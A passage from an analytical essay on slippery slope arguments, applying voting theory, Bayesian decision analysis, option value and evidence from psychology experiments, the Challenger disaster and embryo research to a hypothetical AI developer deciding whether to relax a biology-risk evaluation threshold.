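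A first step may also alter the balance of power. If registration is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and gun owners will have fewer votes when someone proposes confiscation. If a company's safeguards team loses its budget or employees resign in protest, the next proposal to relax a threshold will meet less opposition. Customers who use the less restricted models will also have a reason to oppose restoring the restrictions.

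Momentum can build even if the decision-makers stay the same. Passing a registration law could make it easier for supporters of gun control to persuade legislators to go further. In a company, other product teams may ask for a higher trigger after seeing one team get it. Safety staff who have just lost an argument may save their energy for a more important one. But a first step can also make the next one harder. Registration might prompt gun-rights groups to act, or work so badly that voters lose faith in gun control. Similarly, a near miss soon after the trigger rises to 70% would probably make it harder to raise it to 90%.

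Precedent works through the reasons people give for a decision. Suppose a court allows a ban on racist insults because insults are "low-value speech". The same reason could justify banning profanity or flag burning. The court can try to prevent this by ruling that only bigoted insults have low value, but later judges may accept the reason and find the limit unconvincing. Volokh thinks a similar process may have expanded freedom when American courts extended protection from political speech to entertainment and then to most sexual material. One cause was that judges found it hard to distinguish political speech from entertainment.

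Rizzo and Whitman see a slippery slope as a slide from one argument to another, in which people who accept an argument for one decision become more likely to accept similar arguments for later ones. On this view, the reason a company records for a change matters as much as the new threshold. The novice trials might justify a trigger of 70% and no higher, but "competitors already sell models like this" would also justify matching whatever competitors do next.

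A wish for equal treatment can have the same effect. Volokh imagines a state where a change needs 55% of the vote. Only 50% of voters prefer vouchers for all private schools to no vouchers, so that proposal would fail. Vouchers for secular private schools alone get 60%. Extending them to religious schools then also gets 60%, including 20% who wanted no vouchers but think that excluding religious schools is the worst option. Similarly, if a company exempts one product from a safeguard because its customers are vetted, every other team with vetted customers will ask for the same exemption. Some people who opposed the first exemption may support the rest because they think a rule should bind everyone or no one.

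### A vote among nine board members

That last group of people can produce a slide on its own, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that a board of nine is choosing between three policies. It can keep a safety threshold as it is (0), add an exception to it (A) or drop it (B). The members fall into three equal groups:

| Group | Ranking, best to worst | 0 or A? | A or B? | 0 or B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
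| Three keepers | 0, B, A | 0 | B | 0 |
| Three moderates | A, 0, B | A | A | 0 |
| Three droppers | B, A, 0 | A | B | B |
| Result | | A wins 6–3 | B wins 6–3 | 0 wins 6–3 |

The keepers want the threshold to stay as it is. But they think a threshold with an exception gives the public false comfort, so if they can't have the full rule, they would rather drop it openly. The moderates find the current rule a little too strict but would much rather keep it than lose it. The droppers want as few limits as possible.

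A proposal to drop the threshold straight away would lose 6–3, so someone proposes the exception instead. It passes 6–3, with the moderates and the droppers in favour. At a later meeting someone proposes dropping what remains of the threshold. The droppers and, this time, the keepers vote for it, and it also passes 6–3. The board ends up with a policy that six of its nine members like less than the one it started with.

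The slide depends on the keepers' second choice. If they ranked the exception above having no threshold (0, A, B), the proposal to drop the threshold would lose to A by 6 votes to 3, and the board would stay with the exception. Such preferences are called single-peaked, because each person likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The keepers' actual preferences have two peaks, because they rank the exception last. Volokh advises people in the moderates' position to ask how many opponents of B would support it once A is in place, and in a real company somebody could put that question to the opponents directly.

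For the slide to end at B, the board must also be unable to return to 0. After it has dropped the threshold, six members would still prefer the old rule. If one of them can propose restoring it, the proposal passes 6–3 and the board is back where it began. It could then adopt the exception again and repeat the sequence indefinitely, a pattern that voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

Volokh describes several things that can prevent a return to the starting position. In the camera example, the town has already spent the money. In his school voucher example, a change needs 55% of the vote, so the two steps forward pass with 60% and the step back fails with 50%. He also describes a Supreme Court whose nine justices have the same three rankings as the board, but in groups of different sizes. The majority for going back is only 5–4, so one justice who feels bound by the latest precedent can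 prevent it.

The board is harder to trap, because two of the six members who want the old threshold back would have to give up on it before the majority disappeared. Requiring a larger majority wouldn't trap the board either, because all three majorities are the same size, so a rule that blocked the return would also have blocked the exception. For the board to be trapped, something outside the vote has to change. The company might have published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and be unable to recall them. Or the team that ran the tests might be gone, so that restoring the threshold would take a year.

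The order of the votes also matters. The board could first choose between relaxations A and B, then compare the winner with the current rule, 0. B would beat A but lose to 0, so the threshold would not change.

### Voting against a change you like

Suppose that a relaxation can't be reversed and the moderates know how the others will vote. For them, the choice between 0 and A is really a choice between 0 and B, and they prefer 0. They should join the keepers and vote against the exception, which then fails by 6 votes to 3. The slippery slope argument is sound for the moderates. The keepers don't need it, since they dislike the exception anyway. The droppers could accept the whole argument and treat it as a reason to vote for the exception.

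In a real meeting, the moderates would have to guess how the others will vote. One clue is who is promoting the exception. If its keenest promoters want the threshold gone, they may know something about the next vote. Volokh calls this the ad hominem heuristic. He thinks it can be rational for people with little time or information, though it may also make debates nastier.

Honest supporters of a policy can also fail to foresee a slippery slope. Volokh once wrote a newspaper article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could avoid fines by wearing big hats and sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever had been driving. Volokh had not thought of this possibility. He didn't mind fining owners, but some other supporters of the cameras would have.

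Voting down the exception has a downside, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. Six of the nine members think the threshold would be better with the exception, and they may be right. For example, it might let a hospital use the model for vaccine research. They lose that benefit only because the moderates fear what the exception might lead to.

The moderates would vote for the exception if something ruled out B. Volokh gives the example of a constitutional right to own guns, which could make gun owners more willing to accept registration by ruling out a total ban. On this board, A with B ruled out would beat the current rule by 6 votes to 3. But the board's promise never to drop the threshold would not be believable on its own, because six members would rather drop it than live with the exception.

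## How to weigh a possible slide in a decision

The moderates on the nine-member board could foresee exactly where the exception would lead, but the colleagues in the biology-test case can say only that moving the trigger to 70% makes a later move to 90% more likely. The developer then has to decide whether this added risk outweighs the benefit of a better-placed test.

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, by the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), treats a slippery slope argument as advice about a choice. It judges the argument as decision theory would judge the choice, by how probable the bad outcome is and how much it matters. The approach is Bayesian, so it treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in.

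The warning that legalising cocaine will increase heroin use seems stronger than the same warning about legalising cannabis, because the link to heroin is easier to believe. A warning that legalising cannabis will lead more people to listen to reggae is much weaker, even if it is just as likely to come true, because hardly anyone minds reggae. All three arguments have the same form, so the form can't be what makes one of them bad.

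### What sixty students thought

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, tested whether people judge slippery slope arguments by both probability and severity. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University each read four short arguments, on voluntary euthanasia, identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. Each argument came in four versions, with an outcome that was either likely or unlikely and either very bad or moderately bad. In the euthanasia argument with the likely, very bad outcome, legalisation would lead to "medical murder", and the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write. In the version with the unlikely, moderately bad outcome, other patients might feel that their lives were less worthwhile, but the association thought most were unconcerned.

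The students rated how convincing each argument was from 0 to 10. Ratings were highest when the outcome was both likely and very bad, and lowest when it was neither. The test didn't fully separate the two factors, because changing the outcome sometimes also changed the reason for expecting it.

Decision theory also predicts that the two factors multiply. Probability should matter more when the outcome is worse, just as the odds in a lottery matter more when the prize is bigger. The researchers found no reliable sign of this in the experiment and suspected that they had tested too few people. But Corner ran three more versions for his thesis, and when he pooled all four, with 313 participants, he again found strong effects of both factors and no sign that they multiplied. The interaction was significant in only one of the four studies, which tested 97 sixth-formers, and it was the opposite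 of the prediction, with probability making more difference when the outcome was milder.

People may therefore be doing something closer to adding. If so, a dreadful outcome with almost no chance of happening would still make an argument more convincing. The experiments didn't include outcomes that unlikely, so this is a guess, but a worrying one for debates about AI.

*Where Do Slippery Slopes Live* (Stancu, 2024) distinguishes strict Bayesians, who hold reasoning to the standards of probability theory, from soft Bayesians, who start from how people reason and find it broadly compatible with those standards. The students' ratings fit the soft view, but a company deciding about a dangerous model should follow the strict one and multiply the probability of the slide by the harm it would do.

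### The break-even probability

Let *b* be the benefit of relaxing the threshold and *h* the direct harm to expect from relaxing it, even if no further step follows. Let *L* be the loss if the company slides all the way to the bad end. The probability of that end is *p₁* if the company relaxes the threshold and *p₀* if it doesn't. Then:

- relaxing is worth *b* − *h* − *p₁L*
- keeping the threshold is worth −*p₀L*

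So the company should relax the threshold only if

*b* > *h* + (*p₁* − *p₀*)*L*

The term in brackets is the added probability. Corner and his co-authors describe the strength of the argument using only *p₁*, the chance of the bad outcome given the first step. This works if the bad outcome can't happen without the first step. Otherwise it overstates the case for refusing, because some of that risk remains even if the step is refused.

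Suppose that in the biology-test case *b* is 10, *h* is 4 and *L* is 200, all in the same units. Leaving aside any slide, the move to 70% is worth 6, so it breaks even if it raises the probability of a slide by 6 ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points. The colleagues have to show that the move raises the probability by more than that, even if a slide remains unlikely.

Suppose also that five more things have to happen after the move to 70%. Another team asks for a higher trigger, the managers agree to 90%, the company starts testing less often, it cuts the safeguards for models that still cross the line, and finally it releases a model that can give a novice real help with a weapon. The answer depends heavily on how likely each of these is:

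| Assumption | Added probability | Expected loss from the slide | Net value of relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step has a 50% chance | 3.1% | 6.25 | −0.25 |
| Each step has an 80% chance | 33% | 65.5 | −59.5 |
| 50% a step, but the bad end had a 2% chance anyway | 1.1% | 2.25 | +3.75 |
| 50% a step, but the company catches and reverses half of all slides | 1.6% | 3.1 | +2.9 |

The first, second and fourth rows assume that the bad end could not happen if the company kept the trigger at 50%. The fourth also assumes that the company catches a slide before it does any damage.

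In the first row the colleagues win narrowly. If each step had a 49% chance instead of 50%, the added probability would be 2.8% and the developer would win. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of a company's managers to within one percentage point, so it is sensible to treat the two sides as level. At 80% a step the colleagues win easily, and they would still win if the company caught half of all slides. The two sides would gain most from finding out whether the chance of each step is nearer 50% or 80%, perhaps by checking how often managers have granted such requests in the past.

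The sum also leaves out the harm done if the slide stops halfway. Suppose the third step, cutting the frequency of tests, did damage worth 20 by itself. With a one in eight chance of that step happening, the expected loss would rise by 2.5. Some of the later steps might be improvements, and their benefits should also go into the sum.

### Why the steps need conditional probabilities

The 50% in the table has to be the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Using the general frequency of each step instead can give a badly wrong answer.

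If half of all companies grant nine in ten requests to relax a rule and the other half grant one in ten, managers grant half of the requests overall. A company picked at random then has about a 30% chance of granting five in a row, because the lenient companies have a 59% chance and the strict ones almost none. Multiplying five 50% chances together would wrongly give 3.1%. Granting the first request makes it more likely that the company is a lenient one, so the chance that it grants the second is 82%. If it grants the second too, the chance that it grants the third is 89%.

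The error can go the other way. A near miss after the third step might frighten the managers so much that they become very unlikely to take the fourth, even if companies in general take that step fairly often.

However, the 30% doesn't measure how much the first decision raises the probability. A lenient company would probably have granted the later requests whatever it decided about the first. The colleagues therefore need to estimate the conditional probabilities twice, once assuming the company has moved to 70% and once assuming it has stayed at 50%. A history of granting requests shows that *p₁* is high, but doesn't by itself show that *p₀* is lower.

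### Waiting to find out

The developer could also keep the threshold for a year and decide when it knows more, rather than choosing now whether to relax it. Economists have studied this kind of choice since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which examined when to develop wild land that nobody could later restore.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the model with two periods. Someone can develop the land now or later, and before the second period they learn how much it is worth developed and wild. If they develop it now, they cannot undo it. If they wait, they can choose whichever use turns out to be worth more.

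For the biology test, suppose the company can't go back once it has raised the trigger to 70%, and that raising it would be worth 3 in the first year. By the end of that year, trials with novices will show whether models scoring between 50% and 70% are harmless. The company thinks there is a 70% chance they are. If so, the new trigger will be worth 10 from then on, and if not, it will be worth −15. Keeping the old trigger is worth 0 throughout.

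Moving now is worth 3 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 15), which is 5.5. A careless analyst might value waiting at only 2.5, by assuming that the company will move next year on its present guess. But a company that waits for the results will move only if they are good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, and is the better choice. The difference between 7 and 2.5 is the option value, here 4.5. In general it is

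E[max(*K*, *R*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*R*])

where *K* and *R* are the later values of keeping and relaxing the threshold, and E stands for the average over what the company might learn. The first term is for someone who chooses after learning and the second for someone who chooses before. Fisher shows that the difference is never negative. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, so it applies to a company that cares only about averages.

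Option value gives the colleagues a reason to delay even if there is no slide, but it isn't always enough to justify waiting. If the first year of the new trigger were worth more than 4.5, the company should switch now. Waiting has no option value if the trials can't settle the matter, or if the company will have replaced all the affected models by the time the results arrive.

The decision also depends on how hard the change would be to reverse. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that people define "irreversible" poorly, since time runs in one direction and every loss is irreversible in some sense. A company can restore a number in a policy document in an afternoon, but it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. Most relaxations lie between the two. If the company in the example would restore the old trigger half the time after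 bad results, moving now would be worth 7.75, which is better than waiting.

A slope mechanism, such as the safeguards team losing its budget, can make a reversible decision partly irreversible. The colleagues should ask how likely the company would be to restore the old trigger, rather than whether its rules allow it.

Keeping a threshold can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, for example when firms buy equipment with only one use. A developer might build an expensive testing laboratory around the 50% trigger, or lose a medical research partner that never returns.

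Another complication arises if the company can learn only by taking the first step. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fails in some slippery slope cases. For example, some critics oppose research into cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, because they think the research will lead to using the technique. The Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* argues in reply that more research may be the only way to find out whether using it would be bad. The company can make the same argument for a change whose effects show up only in ordinary use, but not for changing the biology trigger, because it can run the novice trials on models it hasn't released.

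### When nobody knows the odds

The colleagues may object that all these probabilities are made up. They might think that the chance of each step could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, with no reason to prefer one figure to another. The added probability then lies between 0.2% and 33%, a range that includes the break-even figure of 3%.

One response is to compare the worst case for each option. For relaxing the threshold, the worst case is at the top of the range, where relaxing is worth −59.5. Keeping the threshold is worth 0 by assumption, so by this rule the company should keep it. The rule is close to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen.

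Some philosophers now defend slippery slope arguments in this way. Critics have called the warnings about climate research weak because they seem to rest on dubious predictions. *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (Andow, 2023) suggests reading the warnings as appeals to a precautionary principle instead. *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends a "precautionary slippery slope argument" for wider use in science and policy. If Andow and Fumagalli are right, the colleagues could have a good argument even if they can't say that a slide is probable.

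But the colleagues would still need evidence, because if they looked only at the worst case, anyone could gain more influence over the decision by imagining a worse one. They could reasonably require that the mechanism behind the slide has operated before, in this company or one like it.

The worst-case method also assumed that keeping the threshold was safe. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search for Climate Safety* points out that people generally apply the precautionary principle when the status quo is safe and something new might be dangerous. With geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate, both acting and not acting carry risks. Relaxing a badly placed safety threshold and keeping it both carry risks too. If staff have learned to ignore its alarms, the worst case for keeping it could also be a dangerous release.

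This is especially important when the last step is a catastrophe. Suppose *L* is 20,000 instead of 200, while *b* and *h* stay the same. The break-even probability falls to 0.03%, so any added probability above that justifies refusing. But with figures this small, it is hard to know whether the added probability is even positive. The 70% trigger might add 0.05% by setting a precedent and take away 0.1% by making staff trust the test again, and the larger loss multiplies both numbers. The direct harm *h* would probably be larger too, if the models between 50% and 70% had any chance of contributing to the same catastrophe.

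### Why the best decision each time can be a bad policy

Even with better estimates, a company could apply the break-even rule correctly to every proposed relaxation and still do worse than one that had limited its own freedom to relax thresholds.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how making the best decision at each point can lead to a worse outcome overall. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, its best course is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the government ends up paying to protect houses it never wanted there.

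Inflation was their main example. In their model, unemployment falls below its usual level only when prices rise faster than people expected. A government choosing the best policy each year is tempted to create a little surprise inflation. People learn to expect it, and the country then has high inflation without lower unemployment.

A threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose a company loses 3 if its product team prepares safeguards before launch. If the team doesn't prepare them, the company can delay the release and lose 20, or relax the threshold and add risk equivalent to a loss of 8. On launch day, relaxing is better than delaying. The team knows this months ahead, so it doesn't prepare the safeguards, and the company loses 8. If everyone had been certain that the company would delay the release, the team would have prepared the safeguards and the company would have lost only 3.

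Kydland and Prescott say that this happens even when the policymaker considers the whole future. Such a policymaker still leaves out the effect of a decision on people who acted earlier because they expected it. By launch day the team has already skipped the work, and no decision can change that. A forward-looking estimate of the added probability will therefore leave this effect out, though it should include the lesson that other teams will draw for their next launch.

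The colleagues can address this problem by asking what people would do if they knew the company always decided this way. If people would stop preparing safeguards, the company has a reason to refuse even a relaxation that passes the break-even test. The argument is weaker if staff can't predict how the managers will decide. It fails if no amount of work could have made the safeguards ready, because the company then loses 20 by following a firm rule and gains nothing.

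A firm rule can still allow for change. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require different responses to different circumstances if the policymaker fixes those responses in advance. For example, a company could have written at the start that the biology trigger would rise if novice trials showed that models above it were harmless. Raising the trigger under that provision would not teach anyone that pressure on launch day works.

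### What one relaxation does to trust

Outsiders usually can't see a developer's reasons, so they have to judge it by what it does. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is firm and a 40% chance that it is pliable. The developer then relaxes its threshold in a situation where a firm developer would do so 20% of the time and a pliable one 80% of the time.

Out of 100 such developers, 60 are firm and 40 are pliable. If 12 of the firm ones and 32 of the pliable ones relax, only 12 of the 44 that relax are firm. The outsider's trust that the developer is firm should therefore fall from 60% to 27% after one relaxation, and to 9% after a second of the same kind. If the developer had held out the first time, trust would have risen to 86%.

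These numbers depend on how differently the two types behave. If the developer publishes good trial results first, perhaps 60% of firm companies would make the change too, and trust then falls only to 53%. Outsiders learn little about a company from a relaxation that nearly any careful company would have made. It is therefore a mistake for them to treat every change as a betrayal, or for a developer to expect people to accept an unexplained change as routine.

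This drop in trust is easy to confuse with a slide. Suppose a firm developer has a 1% chance of reaching the bad end and a pliable one has a 10% chance. The outsider's estimate of the danger rises from 4.6% to 7.5%. That increase of nearly three percentage points is about the same as the break-even figure in the biology case, but the relaxation may have caused none of it and only revealed what sort of company this was.

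An outsider deciding how closely to watch the developer should use the whole increase, but the developer deciding whether to relax should count only what the decision itself causes. The loss of trust may have large effects. For example, careful employees might leave, or a rival might see no point in keeping its own limits. The developer should count these effects as part of *h* if they are direct harms and as part of the added probability if they make the next relaxation easier.

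### Slopes on the other side

Developers and their supporters use slippery slope arguments too. They may say that strict thresholds will lead to stricter ones, then to heavy regulation, and eventually to a permanent halt to AI development. This argument has the same structure as Hahn and Oaksford's textbook example of a weak slippery slope argument, which is that governments shouldn't ban private possession of automatic weapons because a ban would be the first step towards a communist state.

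The gun argument is weak because the probability is so low, and the argument about a halt deserves the same test. Let *M* be the loss from a permanent halt, and *q* the probability that keeping the threshold adds to it. The company should then relax the threshold only if

*b* + *qM* > *h* + (*p₁* − *p₀*)*L*

Suppose *M* is also 200, and that a halt would take five steps with a 50% chance each. The two slopes then cancel, leaving a benefit of 10 against a harm of 4, so the company should relax the trigger. Even if each step towards a halt had only a 30% chance, *qM* would be about 0.5, enough to overturn the colleagues' narrow win in the first row of the table. It would not change the result in the second row. With an 80% chance at each step towards the release of a dangerous model, the company could justify relaxing the trigger only by showing that keeping it adds about 30 percentage points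 to the chance of a halt.

The developer also has to supply what critics demand from the colleagues, starting with a mechanism. It isn't obvious how a company's decision to keep a 50% trigger would make legislators more likely to ban AI. They might copy the trigger into law, where it would be harder to change, and that possibility is worth taking seriously. But legislators might also act because a company had relaxed its threshold and an accident followed. In that case, keeping the threshold would make a halt less likely, so *q* would be negative and the argument would count against the developer.

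The claim that a halt would be permanent needs its own evidence. A permanent halt would have to survive every later attempt to lift it, while the money to be made by lifting it would probably keep growing. If the developer assures the colleagues that its own managers would easily reverse a slide, it can't also assume that voters and legislators would be unable to reverse a halt.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. This is also a prediction about what other people will do, so weighing it requires estimating how likely it is and comparing it with what those rivals would have done anyway.

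## Whether small relaxations lead to larger ones: evidence from experiments and other fields

The break-even calculations for the biology test depended on how much a move to 70% would raise the chance of a later move to 90%, which nobody had measured. Nobody has run an experiment on this with an AI company's board, but psychologists have tested whether accepting one case makes people more willing to accept the next, and spaceflight, embryo research and medicine have records of what happened after people loosened or stretched a rule. The findings are mixed, and one of the best-known has failed a replication.

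### Which Finnish land to protect

Most everyday categories have no precise boundary. People decide whether a new item belongs by comparing it with items already in the category, so accepting a borderline item extends the boundary. For example, someone who learns that a 10 kg dog counts as underweight will probably say the same of a 10.5 kg dog. They would have less reason to if they knew only that a 5 kg dog is underweight and a 15 kg dog is overweight.

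Corner and colleagues used this idea to explain why some slopes might be slippery. They told 60 Cardiff students that Finland bans building on land with an "unusually high number" of large animal species. Two places with 114 and 149 species had not qualified, while two with 224 and 259 had. Half of the students then heard that the government had protected one more place, and had to decide whether to protect another with 179 species. Eleven of 15 students would protect it when the newly protected place had 194 species, but none of 15 would when that place had 218.

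The students seem to have followed the nearest case. A place with 179 species is 15 species away from the one with 194, 30 away from the rejected one with 149, and 39 away from the one with 218.

The other 30 students read a slippery slope argument, in which a housing association opposed protecting the extra place because the place with 179 species would then be protected too. They found the argument more convincing when the extra place had 194 species (an average rating of 4.0) than when it had 218 (2.6). The first group had extended protection to the place with 179 species in the 194-species case.

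In his thesis, Corner repeated the test with 40 students who each decided twice whether to protect a place with 179 species, first after hearing about a protected place with 218 and then after hearing about one with 194. Half said yes the second time, significantly more than the first, and nobody switched from yes to no. To test a category without numbers, he had another 52 students read about an island that sorts crimes into those punished by less than 20 years in prison and those punished by more. If the islanders had put assault with a knife in the lighter group, students leaned towards putting assault with a gun there too, with an average of 5.2 out of 10, compared with 3.8 if the first crime was unarmed assault.

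In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) found that people's confidence in their classifications predicted how strong they thought a slippery slope argument was. How strongly the two were linked depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were.

The Finnish experiment supports the colleagues in the biology-test case less than it seems to. The smaller extension, to a place with 218 species, produced no slide. That number is barely below the 224 that already qualified, while the larger extension, to 194, is much closer to 179. People accepted 179 when they had a precedent close to it. On this evidence, a trigger of 85% would do more than one of 70% to make 90% look acceptable. A series of small steps might still lead there, but the experiment didn't test that. It also had no group that wasn't told about an extra place, so nobody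 knows how many students would have protected the place with 179 species anyway.

### Pennies in a jar

Classifying land is a matter of judgement. Other researchers have asked whether people also slide into doing, or tolerating, things they know to be wrong.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people, mostly students, photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject estimates of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but the computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate outside that range. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost 50 cents in expected fines, an expected gain of only 6 cents.

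For half of the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, people approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. In a second study with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12% over two rounds.

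The second study also asked participants for their own estimates and paid them for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. The first group had come to believe part of the exaggeration, which could be an honest mistake rather than a lowered standard, since nobody had told them how much was in those jars.

In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stood by the paper's claims, because a direct replication of a representative study, in which he had taken part, had not confirmed the original results. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Francesca Gino report what they know about the data. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn,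 Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) had begun to publish what they described as evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-authored. Gino denies wrongdoing. The 52% and 24% figures are not a reliable basis for estimating a slippery slope effect, though a failed replication doesn't prove that gradual change has no effect.

The other main experiments that support a slope concern people's own cheating. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, ran four studies in which participants had a series of opportunities to cheat. They concluded that small lapses make larger ones more likely through moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse their own bad conduct. A small wrong is easy to excuse, and people can then use the same excuse for a bigger one. In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *the slippery slope is all downhill*, Michael Christian,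 one of the team, says the puzzle behind the research was that unethical behaviour is common even though most people think of themselves as ethical.

The slide was not inevitable. In one experiment, researchers prevented cheating by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025), which reviews earlier research, reports that people disengage more easily when they feel unfairly treated or their self-control is worn down.

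### A banquet or a holiday

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found the reverse in four experiments. In the first, described in Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival in an auction. Some could invite the public official in charge to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in the bidding, and later take him on a private holiday, which gave them a bigger one. The rest could offer the holiday from the start. According to Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, the two conditions differed only in whether a small bribe came before the big one.

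More people attempted the big bribe when they could go straight to it. Neither the payoffs, which the researchers kept constant, nor people's moral judgements of the acts explained the difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that a single large act may appeal because it brings the whole benefit at once and requires only one excuse.

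Differences between the experiments could explain why this result conflicts with Welsh's. A banquet for an official who is judging your bid is already a bribe, so a player who offers one knows he is bribing someone and may be on guard afterwards. Welsh's team also studied offences that grew over a series of rounds, which gave participants more chances to accept an excuse than Köbis's players, who had only one minor bribe before the severe one.

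Neither experiment measures the added probability that the developer needs. Köbis compared people who met a small temptation before a large one with people who met the large one immediately, so nobody in the second group had turned down the small one, a banquet. The large bribe was also available to both groups. Many of Volokh's mechanisms work by making affordable or respectable a later step that would otherwise never have come up, and an experiment that makes the last step available to everybody can't detect them.

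So the results are compatible, but together they show that serious misconduct does not always grow out of minor misconduct. They also suggest that a company could refuse every small request and still make a large change all at once if the opportunity were valuable enough.

Professionals may be less sensitive to gradual change than students in either experiment. In *Why financial executives do bad things*, executives decided whether to misreport earnings. They were willing to do so when their chief financial officer was kind to staff and relaxed about earnings, whether or not smaller indiscretions had come first. A harsh chief financial officer did not make it easier for them to move from minor indiscretions to misreporting. Auditors who assessed the same situations ignored whether misconduct had built up gradually. They also saw more risk of fraud under the harsh boss, and so misjudged which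 boss posed the greater risk.

### The O-rings

Laboratory studies rarely last long enough for a standard to become part of an organisation's routine, whereas at NASA there were more than four years for this to happen.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint would still hold, and kept flying. More damage followed, some of it worse, and each time the reviewers found reasons to accept it. In 1985, after hot gas had burned through a main ring and reached its backup, the manager of the booster project placed a formal constraint on launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved the next launch did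 not know about the constraint or the waivers. On 28 January 1986, a cold morning, a joint on the *Challenger* failed and all seven crew members died.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission of inquiry, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's criteria for certifying flights often developed "a gradually decreasing strictness". If a shuttle flew with a defect and came back, officials took this as evidence that it could safely fly with the defect again. On one flight the gas eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut through a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was happening that nobody understood, and the damage might go deeper next time.

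He also reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The record of success could hardly show which estimate was right, because even at 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79%.

Feynman found that the group checking the shuttle's software had kept its standards, and he saw no sign there of the self-deception he found among those responsible for the boosters and engines. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the software tests because they had gone so well for so long, and he urged NASA to resist the suggestion. Both parts of the organisation faced the same launch schedule, so pressure alone does not explain why standards fell for the boosters and engines.

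The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People come to accept, one decision at a time, evidence that departs from what they originally expected. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules. They recorded each anomaly as a risk, reviewed it and formally accepted it, and the accepted level then became the standard for judging the next one. This is much closer to a company revising a threshold than bribery is, because nobody has to believe they are doing anything wrong.

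Vaughan's evidence is also stronger than a sequence of events, because people in the recorded reviews cited earlier flights as a reason to accept later ones, which is the precedent mechanism. It is still one case, and she chose it because it ended in disaster. Organisations accept small anomalies all the time, so anyone who looks back from an accident will nearly always find some. To learn whether accepting them makes accidents more likely, researchers would also need to study organisations that relaxed a standard and had no accident, which hardly anyone does.

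The same mistake contributed to the decision to launch. The night before, engineers warned about the cold, but the discussion focused on past flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on every launch below 61°F (16°C) but on only four of the 21 launches at or above that temperature.

Aviation regulators relaxed one safety limit in steps, and it went well. American regulators used to keep twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine failed. They allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, and some aircraft now have approval for more than five hours. Regulators in the 1950s would surely have refused five hours, but engines have since become far more reliable, and airlines had to prove their reliability before they got the longer limits.

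### Fourteen days

Embryo research shows what can happen to a limit that people set deliberately, knowing it was somewhat arbitrary. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. At about that age a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee accepted that development has no single decisive moment, but thought public concern called for a precise limit. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and several other countries adopted it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, included it in 2006.

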